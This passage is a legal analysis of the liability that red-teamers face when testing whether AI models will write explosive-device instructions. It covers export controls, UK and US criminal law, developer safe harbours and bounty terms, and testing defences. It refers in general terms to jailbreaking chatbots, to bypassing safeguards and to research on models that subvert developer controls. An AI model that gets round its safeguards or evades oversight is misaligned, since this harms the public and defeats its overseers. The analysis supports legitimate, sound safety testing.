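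Red-teamers usually ask about improvised devices, which neither list describes well. A prosecutor could argue that the ITAR's control on bombs includes home-made ones. A tester could reply that the ITAR exist to protect military technology, and that a crude device made from ordinary products offers no military advantage. If neither list covers the device, the instructions usually fall into a residual EAR category that needs no licence for most countries. The legal risk is much clearer if a model describes a military charge or a commercial detonator. Testers who cannot tell which rules apply can ask the State Department for a ruling, but they are unlikely to get one during a pre-release test, which lasts only a few weeks.

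#### Why a colleague's nationality matters

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains that a release can happen through conversation or visual inspection, so a tester could export information without sending a file. The rule does not cover releases to US permanent residents.

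*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of a red-teamer in Washington who sends test results to a British colleague in California. If the results contain controlled information, the red-teamer has exported it to the UK. The same problem arises when an independent tester reports a fault to a developer, because the tester rarely knows the nationality of everyone who reads the company's security inbox. The tester can avoid this risk by describing the fault in the first report without attaching the model's answer.

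The ITAR also control "defence services", which include helping a foreign person to design or make a defence article. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020) notes that even oral teaching of a foreign national can count. The rule can apply even when all the information is public. An American expert who corrects a model's instructions in front of a foreign colleague therefore takes a greater risk than one who only marks them right or wrong.

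### Is a newly written answer public information?

Neither set of rules controls information that is already public, and models learn largely from public text. If a model repeats a passage from a library book, the tester can cite the book. The case is harder when a model combines facts from 20 sources into a procedure that none of them contains.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives three reasons why the exclusions may not cover such an answer:

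- A model can combine scattered facts into new information that nobody has published.
- The ITAR recognise only certain routes into the "public domain", such as bookshops, libraries and some university research. The EAR are broader and accept an open website, so a text can be public under one set of rules but not the other.
- A chatbot writes its answer for one user, which is different from publishing it to everyone, even if anyone can use the chatbot.

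The third reason is clearly right, but it is not sufficient. The rules control information, and a public fact stays public when a model rephrases it, but combining public facts can still add information that the sources lacked. The tester has a good argument that the answer contains nothing new if each step and the order of the steps appear in public documents, though that argument mostly fails if the model filled a gap that human readers had been unable to fill.

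A grader can help an export lawyer by recording where each important step already appears in public. Tech Against Terrorism's measure of "uplift" is less useful, because a model may score highly just by searching faster than a person. GAO conceded that its tests produced no new information, which is closer to what the lawyer needs.

#### The research exclusion

The EAR also exclude information that arises from "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* state that the research qualifies even if no journal accepts it. Company researchers can use this exclusion, whereas the ITAR version applies only to universities and colleges in the United States.

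The exclusion for fundamental research fits red-teaming badly because responsible testers publish their scores and withhold the instructions. Only the scores count as fundamental research, since nobody intends to publish the instructions. Under BIS's rule on fundamental research, if researchers choose to restrict some of their results, the restricted part can become subject to the EAR.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) treats a manuscript as published when its author sends it to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers, provided the author intends to make the information public. An appendix of full answers that a red team plans to delete before publication does not meet that condition.

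Publishing all the results would solve the problem under the EAR, because information on an open website is no longer subject to the regulations. But the results include the instructions, which are the part that criminal law gives testers most reason to withhold. Publishing them would make them available to anyone and could be a crime in France, for example.

A contract can also remove the exclusion. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that they lose it if they let a sponsor approve their publications or accept limits on the research team's nationality. A developer that invites academics to test a model often wants to approve what they publish, and may also want to limit the team's nationality.

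### What officials and scholars have said about AI outputs

*Just Security* argues that it makes no difference who or what wrote a text, because both definitions describe what the information does. This is the natural reading of the rules. The article also reports an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of military equipment. With an ITAR specialist, the institute judged that every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category.

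The experiment shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The institute did not test the answers by building anything, and it kept the categories secret, so readers cannot tell whether they included explosives.

According to Just Security, if a model gives controlled information to a user abroad, the developer is the most likely exporter because it decides who can use the service. On this view, a foreign tester who prompts an American chatbot from London is the recipient. But US rules can still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, so the tester might need a licence to forward the answer to a colleague in a third country.

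Neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs when the article appeared. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, asked the White House to have both agencies grant general authorisations for safety testing in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "and other sensitive domains", or confirm that companies need none. Bloomfield and colleagues want exceptions for biological tests and similar help for chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. They do not mention conventional explosives, although the deemed export rule creates the same difficulty for tests involving them. They report that a first licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. Both agencies can issue licences that cover repeated transfers to named people over several years, which would suit a permanent red team better than a one-off project.

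#### The Anthropic letter of June 2026

Until 2026, the government focused mostly on chips and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a January 2025 framework was the first to control the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government later rescinded it.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use them to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it disabled the models for everyone.

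The law firm calls the order unprecedented. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubt BIS has that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

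*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The order concerned access to models, so the episode does not settle whether a particular answer about explosives is controlled. It does show that a red-team finding can lead the government to restrict the model itself, which can cut off foreign testers overnight.

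### Liability without intent

Criminal penalties under both sets of US rules require a wilful violation, which generally means the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. A tester who made an honest mistake about a colleague's nationality should therefore not go to prison.

Civil penalties do not require fault, so the agencies can fine a tester who did not know that the answer was controlled. *Just Security* notes that a developer could still be liable if a user tricked its model. A test plan that protects its author under section 842(p) is therefore only a reason for leniency in these cases. *Just Security* recommends that laboratories adopt the "technology control plans" that universities and defence firms already use, which combine staff screening and training with access controls on logs.

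### The UK and the European Union

The UK and EU countries base their military lists largely on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states to coordinate export controls. Its munitions list covers military explosives and explosive devices, and a separate entry covers the related technology. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that information is controlled only if it is "required" to achieve the features that put the item on the list. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt. Governments interpret some of these terms differently, so information that is exempt in the UK may still be controlled in Germany.

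The main practical difference from the United States is that the UK and the EU have no general deemed export rule. A tester in London can normally show a controlled file to an Indian colleague in the same office without an export licence, but may need one to email it to Mumbai. Putting the file in a shared folder that someone abroad can open may also count as a transfer. In the UK, knowingly evading the controls on military technology carries up to ten years in prison.

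British law has the same gap for newly composed text. The barristers' chambers 3PB says Parliament and ministers designed the UK's rules for physical goods and human inventors, before AI systems could combine knowledge on their own.

### What changes when a team builds something

A grader who is unsure whether a model's instructions would work may be tempted to test them physically. The team would then be handling explosives, and a different set of laws would apply.

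In the United States, a person generally needs a federal licence or permit to receive or transport explosives, and a business needs a licence to make them. A finished improvised bomb can also be a "destructive device", which nobody may make without prior federal approval and registration. Breaking either set of rules can lead to ten years in prison, even if the person did not plan to hurt anyone.

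*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* applies earlier, when someone buys the ingredients. It bars members of the public from acquiring, possessing or using certain chemicals above set concentrations, although countries may license some uses. The ban doesn't cover people acting for a trade, business or profession, but sellers must check that these buyers have a plausible need. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. An established chemistry laboratory can easily satisfy these checks, but a software company with no laboratory would look suspicious. A hobbyist who tests chatbots at home counts as a member of the public. Great Britain has a similar licensing system under the Poisons Act 1972.

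The UK's Explosives Regulations 2014 generally require a licence to manufacture explosives, but they exempt limited laboratory analysis, testing and experiments. Someone who complies with the regulations could still face a more serious charge.

#### The lawful object defence

Section 4 of the Explosive Substances Act 1883 covers anyone who makes or knowingly possesses an explosive substance in circumstances that reasonably suggest they have no lawful purpose (a "lawful object"). The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. "Explosive substance" includes ingredients and parts of a device, so a team could commit the offence before assembling anything. The accused must then prove a lawful object on the balance of probabilities. This defence is harder to establish than the one to section 58, where the prosecution has to disprove the excuse.

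The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *R v Copeland* (2020). Chez Copeland, a young man with an obsessive interest in the military, had made a small amount of explosive at home and set off other mixtures in the garden. He said he wanted to understand how explosives worked. Prosecutors charged him under section 4, and also under section 58 for the information he had collected. The trial judge ruled that curiosity and experiment could not be lawful objects.

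The Supreme Court disagreed by three votes to two. Lord Sales reasoned that experimentation and self-education are purposes in the ordinary sense of the word, and that no law forbids them. He gave the example of someone in a commercial research laboratory, who could rely on research as a lawful object without a precise plan for using the substance. The decision allowed Copeland to put his defence to a jury, but did not acquit him.

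A red team could use the same argument, since checking a model's answer is a form of research. But the defence fails if the accused also had an unlawful purpose, or knew the experiment might harm other people or their property and took that risk without justification. Seven months later, in *Flint & Anor, R v* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this limit to Anthony Holmes, who had made explosives at home and was serving five years. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that Holmes could have no lawful object without a licence. The court still upheld his convictions, because his explosions had damaged property and disturbed the neighbourhood. It added that any experiment putting other people or property at risk falls outside the defence.

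*Copeland* therefore offers some protection to a qualified team in a suitable laboratory, but very little to a software engineer who has neither the qualifications nor the facilities. The Attorney General must also consent to a prosecution but, as with section 58, this does not prevent an arrest.

#### Checking on paper

Rules on explosives and precursors apply to substances and devices, so an expert who only reads an answer does not break them. The expert can compare the answer with established chemistry, identify missing or impossible steps, and estimate whether a competent person could complete the task. GAO's staff took this approach when they interviewed experts about the staff's results.

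An expert who reviews the instructions on paper may miss a practical difficulty that a physical test would reveal, but a developer rarely needs the certainty of a test. If the expert thinks the instructions would probably work, the safeguard has failed, and a test would not change how the developer fixes it. Building the device when a safer method was available could also hurt a team in court, because a jury might doubt that research was its real or only purpose.

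If a physical test is necessary, a government or licensed laboratory should carry it out under its own permissions. The laboratory's licence covers the explosives but not the instructions the red team sends, so the team has to check the export rules before sending instructions to a laboratory abroad.

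## What permission from an AI developer covers

A developer's permission can keep a tester's account open and rule out a lawsuit by that developer. It can also help prove that the tester had an honest purpose, but it cannot make a crime lawful.

### What a tester risks without permission

People who use a commercial chatbot agree to its terms of service, which normally include a usage policy. These policies typically forbid users from seeking help with making weapons or explosives, and many also forbid bypassing the model's safeguards. A tester who jailbreaks a chatbot into writing bomb-making instructions may therefore break both rules. This is generally still a breach even if the tester has a good reason.

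The most likely consequence is a closed account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its system reproduced existing images. A researcher can quickly lose hundreds of dollars in unrefunded subscriptions, and opening a new account is difficult if the company has blocked the old credit card and email address. A tester who relied on the saved chats as a log may also lose access to them.

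The developer could also sue for breach of contract, but it would usually have to show a loss to recover much, and one tester's prompts cost very little. Two American statutes create a more serious risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and copyright law allows them against people who circumvent certain technical protections. Longpre and colleagues think developers could use both against researchers, though they accept that applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to attacks on AI models is complicated.

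Some violations of these statutes are also crimes. Typing a forbidden question into a service the tester has paid for probably should not count as breaking into it, but few independent testers can afford to prove that in court.

### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. All seven had a usage policy, but none had a legal safe harbour that clearly covered every kind of research into a model's behaviour.

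| Developer | Protection for researchers in early 2024 | Way to appeal against a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | None found |
| Meta | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | None found |
| Cohere | Adversarial testing, if the tester reported harmful outputs immediately | None found |
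| Google | None found | None found |
| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

OpenAI extended its protection to cover model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the exact scope of that protection remained unclear. Cohere's rule was the closest fit for an explosives test because Cohere expressly expected testers to produce outputs that broke its usage policy. Testers could use those outputs only to document the results responsibly.

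Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of a legal safe harbour to be that the company must not alone decide who acted in good faith. Otherwise, a company that received an embarrassing report could decide that the report's author had never been protected.

The proposed legal safe harbour goes further than a general promise not to sue. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the computer law, give up copyright claims over circumvention and waive conflicting terms of service for the research only. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would also agree not to restrict research merely because the results might harm its interests.

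To be covered by a developer's permission, researchers would have to test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would break the law. The legal condition matters for explosive-device instructions because fixing the safeguard does not make it lawful to publish them.

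An attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person did, so someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would not qualify. This test works well in a lawsuit, where a court can review the evidence, but much less well for a moderator who has to decide today whether to suspend an account.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their plans in advance. If a filter flagged an account, the company could compare its prompts with the registered topics and dates. Universities and other trusted organisations could vet applicants, and an independent reviewer could hear appeals within about 30 days. These steps would make it harder to falsely claim to be doing research, but would do little for a competent hobbyist with no institution. They accept that the balance between wider research and misuse needs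 more empirical study.

### HackerOne's 2026 terms

HackerOne runs a platform where companies invite outsiders to find flaws in their systems, sometimes for a reward called a bug bounty. On 20 January 2026, it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor as standard wording for its customers to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The full text is in its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

| Subject | What an adopting company promises | Limit |
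|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | To treat good-faith AI research as authorised | Only for AI systems the company owns or controls |
| Terms of service | To exempt the research from rules that would interfere with it | Only "on a limited basis" |
| Legal action | Not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing protections | Binds only the company |
| Claims by others | To make known that the research was in good faith | Only if the researcher asks and the company has the information |
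| Timing | To protect research reported while the programme is active | May not cover a test that nobody reports |

Like the Justice Department, HackerOne counts research as good-faith only if testers design it to avoid harm. Testers who obtain bomb-making instructions can still meet that condition if they handle them carefully. They would probably lose the protection if they posted the instructions online. HackerOne also gives refusing to report a fault until the company pays as an example of conduct that may not qualify.

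The ownership limit affects many ordinary chatbots. If a shop builds its customer-service assistant on an AI laboratory's model, the shop can authorise tests of the assistant but cannot waive the laboratory's rights in the model. A tester checking whether the assistant will explain bomb-making may therefore need permission from both companies.

According to HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, companies have to opt in to the AI version, whereas the older version for security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version does not add any systems to a programme's scope, so a tester who sees a badge on a company's page still has to check that the company has listed the model.

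The guide also recommends that a company not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that it not withdraw protection retroactively. Both safeguards are valuable, but neither is in the statement that the company adopts, so in a dispute the tester would have to argue that the statement should be read in line with the guide.

The statement also does not explicitly promise to restore a suspended account. The exemption from the terms of service gives the tester a good argument for getting the account back, but it does not provide an appeal process or a deadline. HackerOne has therefore standardised most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal but much less of the technical half.

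GitHub, which hosts software code, is more specific in its security bounty terms. It names the computer-crime and copyright laws under which it considers research authorised, and it promises not to report accidental or good-faith violations to law enforcement. A tester negotiating with an AI developer could reasonably ask for both provisions.

### Developers' own programmes

HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but not as an adopter of the AI terms. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes.

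Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, protects people who test information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability. They may do only what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. For explosive-device instructions, this suggests that a tester should stop once one answer shows that the safeguard has failed. But the policy's language suits conventional security flaws, so a tester should first ask whether a harmful answer counts as a vulnerability.

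Researchers must also not disclose details to a third party or the public without notice from Anthropic, which says it wants only to coordinate the timing of publication. An outside explosives expert is a third party, so a tester who sends one a model's answer for grading could break the policy before publishing anything. The permission should therefore mention graders.

OpenAI selects outside specialists for its red-team network from applicants and commissions work from them, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. Membership of the network shows that OpenAI considers someone suitable, but the terms of each engagement determine what that person may test.

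OpenAI accepts reports from anyone acting in good faith, but people who report a security incident must share the information "unconditionally". A tester who wants OpenAI to restrict who reads the instructions should get its agreement before sending them, or leave them out of the first report.

Bounties for harmful content can be narrower than their names suggest. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI invited researchers to defeat safeguards against biological and chemical weapons content. Permission to test those subjects does not automatically cover instructions for a conventional bomb. The same applies to outside tests that companies commission before a release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity among the subjects tested for GPT-5, but does not mention ordinary explosives.

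### Embedded assessors

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. The assessors get much deeper access than they would through a bug bounty, and in return the companies have more control over who does the work and what they publish.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, would receive "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

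In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the organisation could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the extent of the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The same right would suit an explosives test particularly well, because the tester could withhold the instructions and still tell readers how much of the evidence they cannot see.

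On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. The terms vary:

- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project without payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.
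- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees tell it, unless it can establish the point independently.

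OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The subject of the work is a greater limitation for a tester interested in explosives. Apollo is studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. An assessor who collected bomb-making instructions during either project would probably exceed the agreed scope, even if they were working in the developer's office.

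The arrangement could still be a good model for explosives testing. If the team works only on the company's equipment, the company can control copies, and team members need not carry the answers home or across a border. But the team still produces and reads the text, so the criminal law of the place where it works still applies.

### What a developer cannot waive

A company can waive its own right to sue a tester and can choose not to complain to the police, unless the law requires it to report. But a prosecutor can bring a charge without the company's agreement, and someone else can still report the tester even if the company promises not to. Longpre and colleagues accept that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal even during red-teaming.

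Permission can prevent a crime when lack of permission is part of the offence. If a law punishes unauthorised access to a computer, the owner's valid consent makes the access authorised, so the tester does not need a defence. Lack of permission is not part of the explosives offences. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act applies to possessing information useful for terrorism whether or not the model's owner agreed, and France's offence of distributing bomb-making methods has no exception for developer-approved distribution.

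A developer's permission also does not waive anyone else's rights or legal powers. A cloud provider may separately ban weapons content, and export authorities can still require a licence before a red-teamer shares the material with a foreign colleague. If somebody misuses a leaked answer, the developer cannot waive the victims' claims.

### Permission as evidence

Permission is still useful because several explosives offences depend on why the tester acted. In the United States, a letter from the developer asking for examples of dangerous answers makes it very hard to argue under section 842(p) that the tester sent them to further a violent crime.

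In the UK, the same letter supports a defence of reasonable excuse, although *R v AY* did not make authority a condition of that defence. A letter that explains why the test needs complete answers is more useful than one that merely calls the recipient a trusted researcher.

Elsewhere, the value of a developer's permission depends on how the offence is worded. In Germany, it can help an employee or contractor show that making instructions available served exclusively professional duties. In Australia, where Belal Khazaal's general claim to be a researcher did not prevent his conviction, permission can link a particular document to a particular test. It is almost no help against New Zealand's basic possession offence, which has no mental element.

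Permission can also count against a tester who ignores its limits. If the developer's permission letter allowed three named people to keep the answers for 30 days, a fourth person who has a copy a year later will struggle to rely on it. The prosecution could use the letter to show that everyone involved knew the material needed strict control.

Some testers have good reason not to ask the developer for permission. GAO tested four chatbots without warning the companies, so none of them could prepare for the test or choose its subject. An organisation that does the same gives up the protection that permission offers and needs other evidence of its purpose, such as a written commission from whoever asked for the work.

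### What a written authorisation should contain

Longpre and colleagues' proposed registration form asks for the researchers' names, affiliations and account keys, together with the sensitive topics they will test and a timetable. An authorisation for explosives testing needs more detail because of the criminal and export rules. It should state:

- which legal entity gives permission, who signs for it and why that person has the power to do so;
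- which people and accounts may take part, including any outside grader;
- which models and versions they may test, and whether products built on those models are included;
- that the testers may seek instructions for explosive devices and try to bypass safeguards, since "safety testing" alone invites an argument about what the company meant;
- why the test needs such answers, which invented characters the testers may use and when they must stop;
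- the start and end dates, who may receive the answers, where the testers may keep them and when they must delete them;
- which contract, computer-access and copyright claims the company gives up, and who will restore an account that a filter suspends;
- when the testers must report faults, how long the company has to fix them and what it may redact from a publication;
- whom the police or a court can contact to confirm the arrangement.

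The letter should also make clear that it comes from the developer, not the government. This keeps the tester from relying on it too heavily and prevents a later accusation that the tester passed it off as a government permit.

Both sides should sign the agreement before the tester sends the first prompt. If the company offers only public terms, the tester should save a dated copy, ask in writing whether the terms cover explosives, and not treat the lack of a reply as permission.

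### Testing an open-weight model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can test it without an account. According to Longpre and colleagues, this is one reason researchers often chose Meta's Llama models. The developer cannot see the prompts or shut the test down, and the tester is not accessing anyone else's computer.

A tester who runs an open-weight model on their own machine is still subject to its licence. Some licences contain few restrictions on use, so the tester may not need contractual permission. Others include a usage policy, and a request about explosives can breach the licence even if the model runs locally. Meta's protection for security research on Llama 2 covered problems such as extracting training data, and Meta reserved the right to withdraw access to the model at its discretion. A tester who rents a server to run the model is also subject to the hosting company's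 terms.

If somebody has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the modified version anonymously, the tester may have nobody to ask for permission. The original developer can waive its own claims over the model, but it has no particular reason to vouch for a test of a version it did not release.

The greater difficulty for testers of open-weight models is evidence. With a closed model, the developer's logs and emails can support the tester's account. An open-weight tester may hold the only record, on the same laptop as the instructions. The best substitute for the developer's records is advance approval from someone else who knows about the work, such as an employer, a client or a university ethics committee. Like the developer, they cannot authorise a crime, but they can confirm that the test had a purpose, a limit and an end date before the model produced its first answer.

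## Which existing laws protect authorised testers

No law in the United Kingdom, the United States or the European Union expressly exempts testers from criminal liability for checking whether AI models will write bomb-making instructions, and a developer cannot grant that exemption itself. The UK's technology testing defence comes closest, but it covers only a fixed list of offences, mostly about sexual images, which includes no terrorism or explosives offence.

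Testers accused of producing or holding explosive-device instructions depend for protection on each country's ordinary criminal law, or on permit schemes in Germany and New Zealand, which may not cover AI outputs.

### The UK's technology testing defence

A tester who prompts an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material may have committed a serious crime. English law treats generating such an image as "making" it, an offence with no general defence for people with a legitimate reason. Developers and child-protection groups have therefore had to rely on indirect and imperfect tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

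Explosives testers have a similar problem, because they can't be sure whether a safeguard works without risking obtaining the text it should block. Their legal position is better, since section 58 of the Terrorism Act gives a defence to anyone with a reasonable excuse. But a jury judges that excuse after the event, whereas a minister would authorise a tester beforehand.

The government's original bill let ministers authorise tests only for tools that generate child sexual abuse images. In November 2025 the government proposed extending this power to cover extreme pornography, intimate images created or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing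 Bill Debate*).

The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. Sections 111 and 112, which contain the power, came into force across the UK on 29 June.

#### How a tester would get the defence

Section 111 does not protect anyone by itself. A tester can use the defence only after several steps:

1. The Secretary of State drafts regulations that create the defence, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.
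2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The Secretary of State authorises the tester, usually with conditions.
4. The tester keeps to the authorised activity.

Section 111 is in force, but ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under it yet. Without them, a company that generated illegal images today could not use the section as a defence.

AISI expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. An academic group might qualify, but a hobbyist almost certainly would not. Parliament would not vote on individual authorisations. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) justifies this by saying the list of testers may change and ministers need to act quickly to avoid gaps in testing.

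AISI and the Home Office plan to consult industry, child-safety groups, police and academics about the conditions, which should prevent leaks, limit the tests and protect the researchers' wellbeing. The regulations can let the Secretary of State change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and can require testers to pay fees to recover the scheme's running costs.

The regulations can also make breaking a condition a crime punishable only by a fine. If they make compliance part of the defence, however, a tester who breaks a condition could also be prosecuted for the original offence, which may carry a prison sentence.

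The Act's definition of testing includes activities "in connection with" a test, so regulations can probably protect storing an output and showing it to a grader, as well as generating it. Publishing the output would be much harder to describe as part of the test.

#### Which offences it covers

The Act has separate lists for England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland. The list for England and Wales covers these offences:

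| Subject | Listed offences |
|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | Making, sharing or possessing illegal images; image generators designed for abuse material; possessing a manual on abusing children |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing extreme pornographic images; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation |
| Intimate images | Sharing an intimate image without consent; creating a fake one of an adult or asking someone to create it |
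| General offences | Publishing an obscene article; sending indecent messages over a public network |

The list also limits which tests ministers can authorise. The Act allows tests for "prohibited material", which means anything that could give rise to a listed offence. Section 58 is not on the list, so ministers cannot use section 111 to authorise a test aimed at bomb-making instructions.

The new defence would not answer a charge under section 58 for the instructions the model returned, even if it answered a charge under either of the two general offences. Both of those offences extend beyond sexual material. The offence of sending indecent messages also covers menacing ones, so it could conceivably apply to a tester's invented threats, and English courts have applied obscenity law to a book about drug-taking.

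Section 99 of the same Act makes it an offence to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images, but section 112 does not list this offence. Section 99 has its own defences for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A tester with permission to check whether a model can create such images would need another defence if the test involved adapting a model for that purpose.

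The listed offence most similar to section 58 is possessing a manual on abusing children, since both concern documents that tell people how to commit serious crimes. By listing it, Parliament accepted that a tester may need to obtain and keep dangerous written instructions to prevent their misuse. There is no obvious practical reason why the same scheme could not work for explosives.

#### Could ministers add terrorism offences?

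Section 112 lets the Secretary of State amend the list by regulations, which both Houses must approve. It does not expressly require added offences to concern sexual material. On a literal reading, ministers could add section 58, and "prohibited material" would then automatically include bomb-making instructions.

The Home Office gave Parliament a narrower reason for this power in its memorandum, which says ministers need to update the list after "changes to the criminal law relating to prohibited images". The Scottish Parliament or Northern Ireland Assembly might create a relevant offence, or Westminster might create one and forget to add it. Neither explanation fits section 58, which concerns information useful for terrorism rather than images, dates from 2000 and falls under Westminster's control.

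Lord Hanson put it more loosely in the House of Lords, saying ministers could amend the list "as the law evolves". That still suggests updating an existing scheme more than extending it to a new subject. Section 111 is also headed "Obscenity etc offences" and appears in a chapter on sexual offences.

British courts tend to read powers to amend Acts of Parliament narrowly if their scope is in doubt. In the *Public Law Project* case (2016), ministers had a power to change which services qualified for civil legal aid, and tried to use it to exclude people who failed a residence test. The Supreme Court held that the power did not let them exclude a group of people for reasons unrelated to the services they needed.

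Ministers could reply that section 112 is clear, because it expressly lets them change which offences count. They could also cite the House of Lords' decision in *Spath Holme* (2001), which made it difficult to use a minister's statements in Parliament to limit a broad power. Such statements might be relevant if the minister had categorically promised not to use the power in a particular way, but Lord Hanson made no such promise when he introduced the amendments.

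The literal argument is credible, but the purpose of the scheme supports the opposite reading, so regulations adding section 58 would be open to a serious legal challenge. If a court struck them down, testers who had relied on them might lose their defence. A court might then stop a prosecution as unfair because a minister had approved the conduct, but testers should not have to depend on that. A new Act of Parliament would remove the doubt.

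### American protections for researchers

The American rules that people most often call safe harbours for security researchers cover access to computers and software, but liability for bomb-making information depends on what someone does with it and why.

#### The Justice Department's policy

The Justice Department's 2022 policy directs federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the evidence shows that the accused was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The policy does not mention section 842(p), the offence of distributing bomb-making information, so a prosecutor considering that charge would have no duty to apply it.

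Even for computer charges, the policy is only internal guidance, so the accused cannot ask a court to enforce it.

A tester may also struggle to show that a harmful answer is a security flaw. A jailbreak resembles one because it defeats a safeguard. If a chatbot explains bomb-making in reply to a plain question, the tester has not bypassed any safeguard, though the developer may have just as much reason to fix the problem.

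The policy could still help indirectly. If prosecutors investigated a tester for gaining unauthorised access to a model and accepted that the work was good-faith research, they would find it difficult to argue that the same tester sent the model's answer to its developer in order to help a bomber. The prosecutors' assessment would support the tester's account of the mental element, although it would not bind a jury.

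#### The Copyright Office's decision

Section 1201 of US copyright law bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office reviews requests for temporary exemptions every three years. For the 2024 review, supporters of independent AI research asked for an exemption that would let researchers bypass these measures to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

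The US Copyright Office recommended against a proposed exemption for AI researchers from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed that advice in October 2024. The office found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not restore a researcher's account after a company suspended it.

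Under this reasoning, some common techniques, such as using carefully worded prompts to get past a model's safeguards, may not count as bypassing an access control under section 1201, in which case testers would not need an exemption for them. Techniques that break into protected software may still be illegal.

An exemption would have protected testers for bypassing the measure, but it would not have changed their liability under explosives law for storing or sharing the model's answer.

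#### State laws on frontier AI

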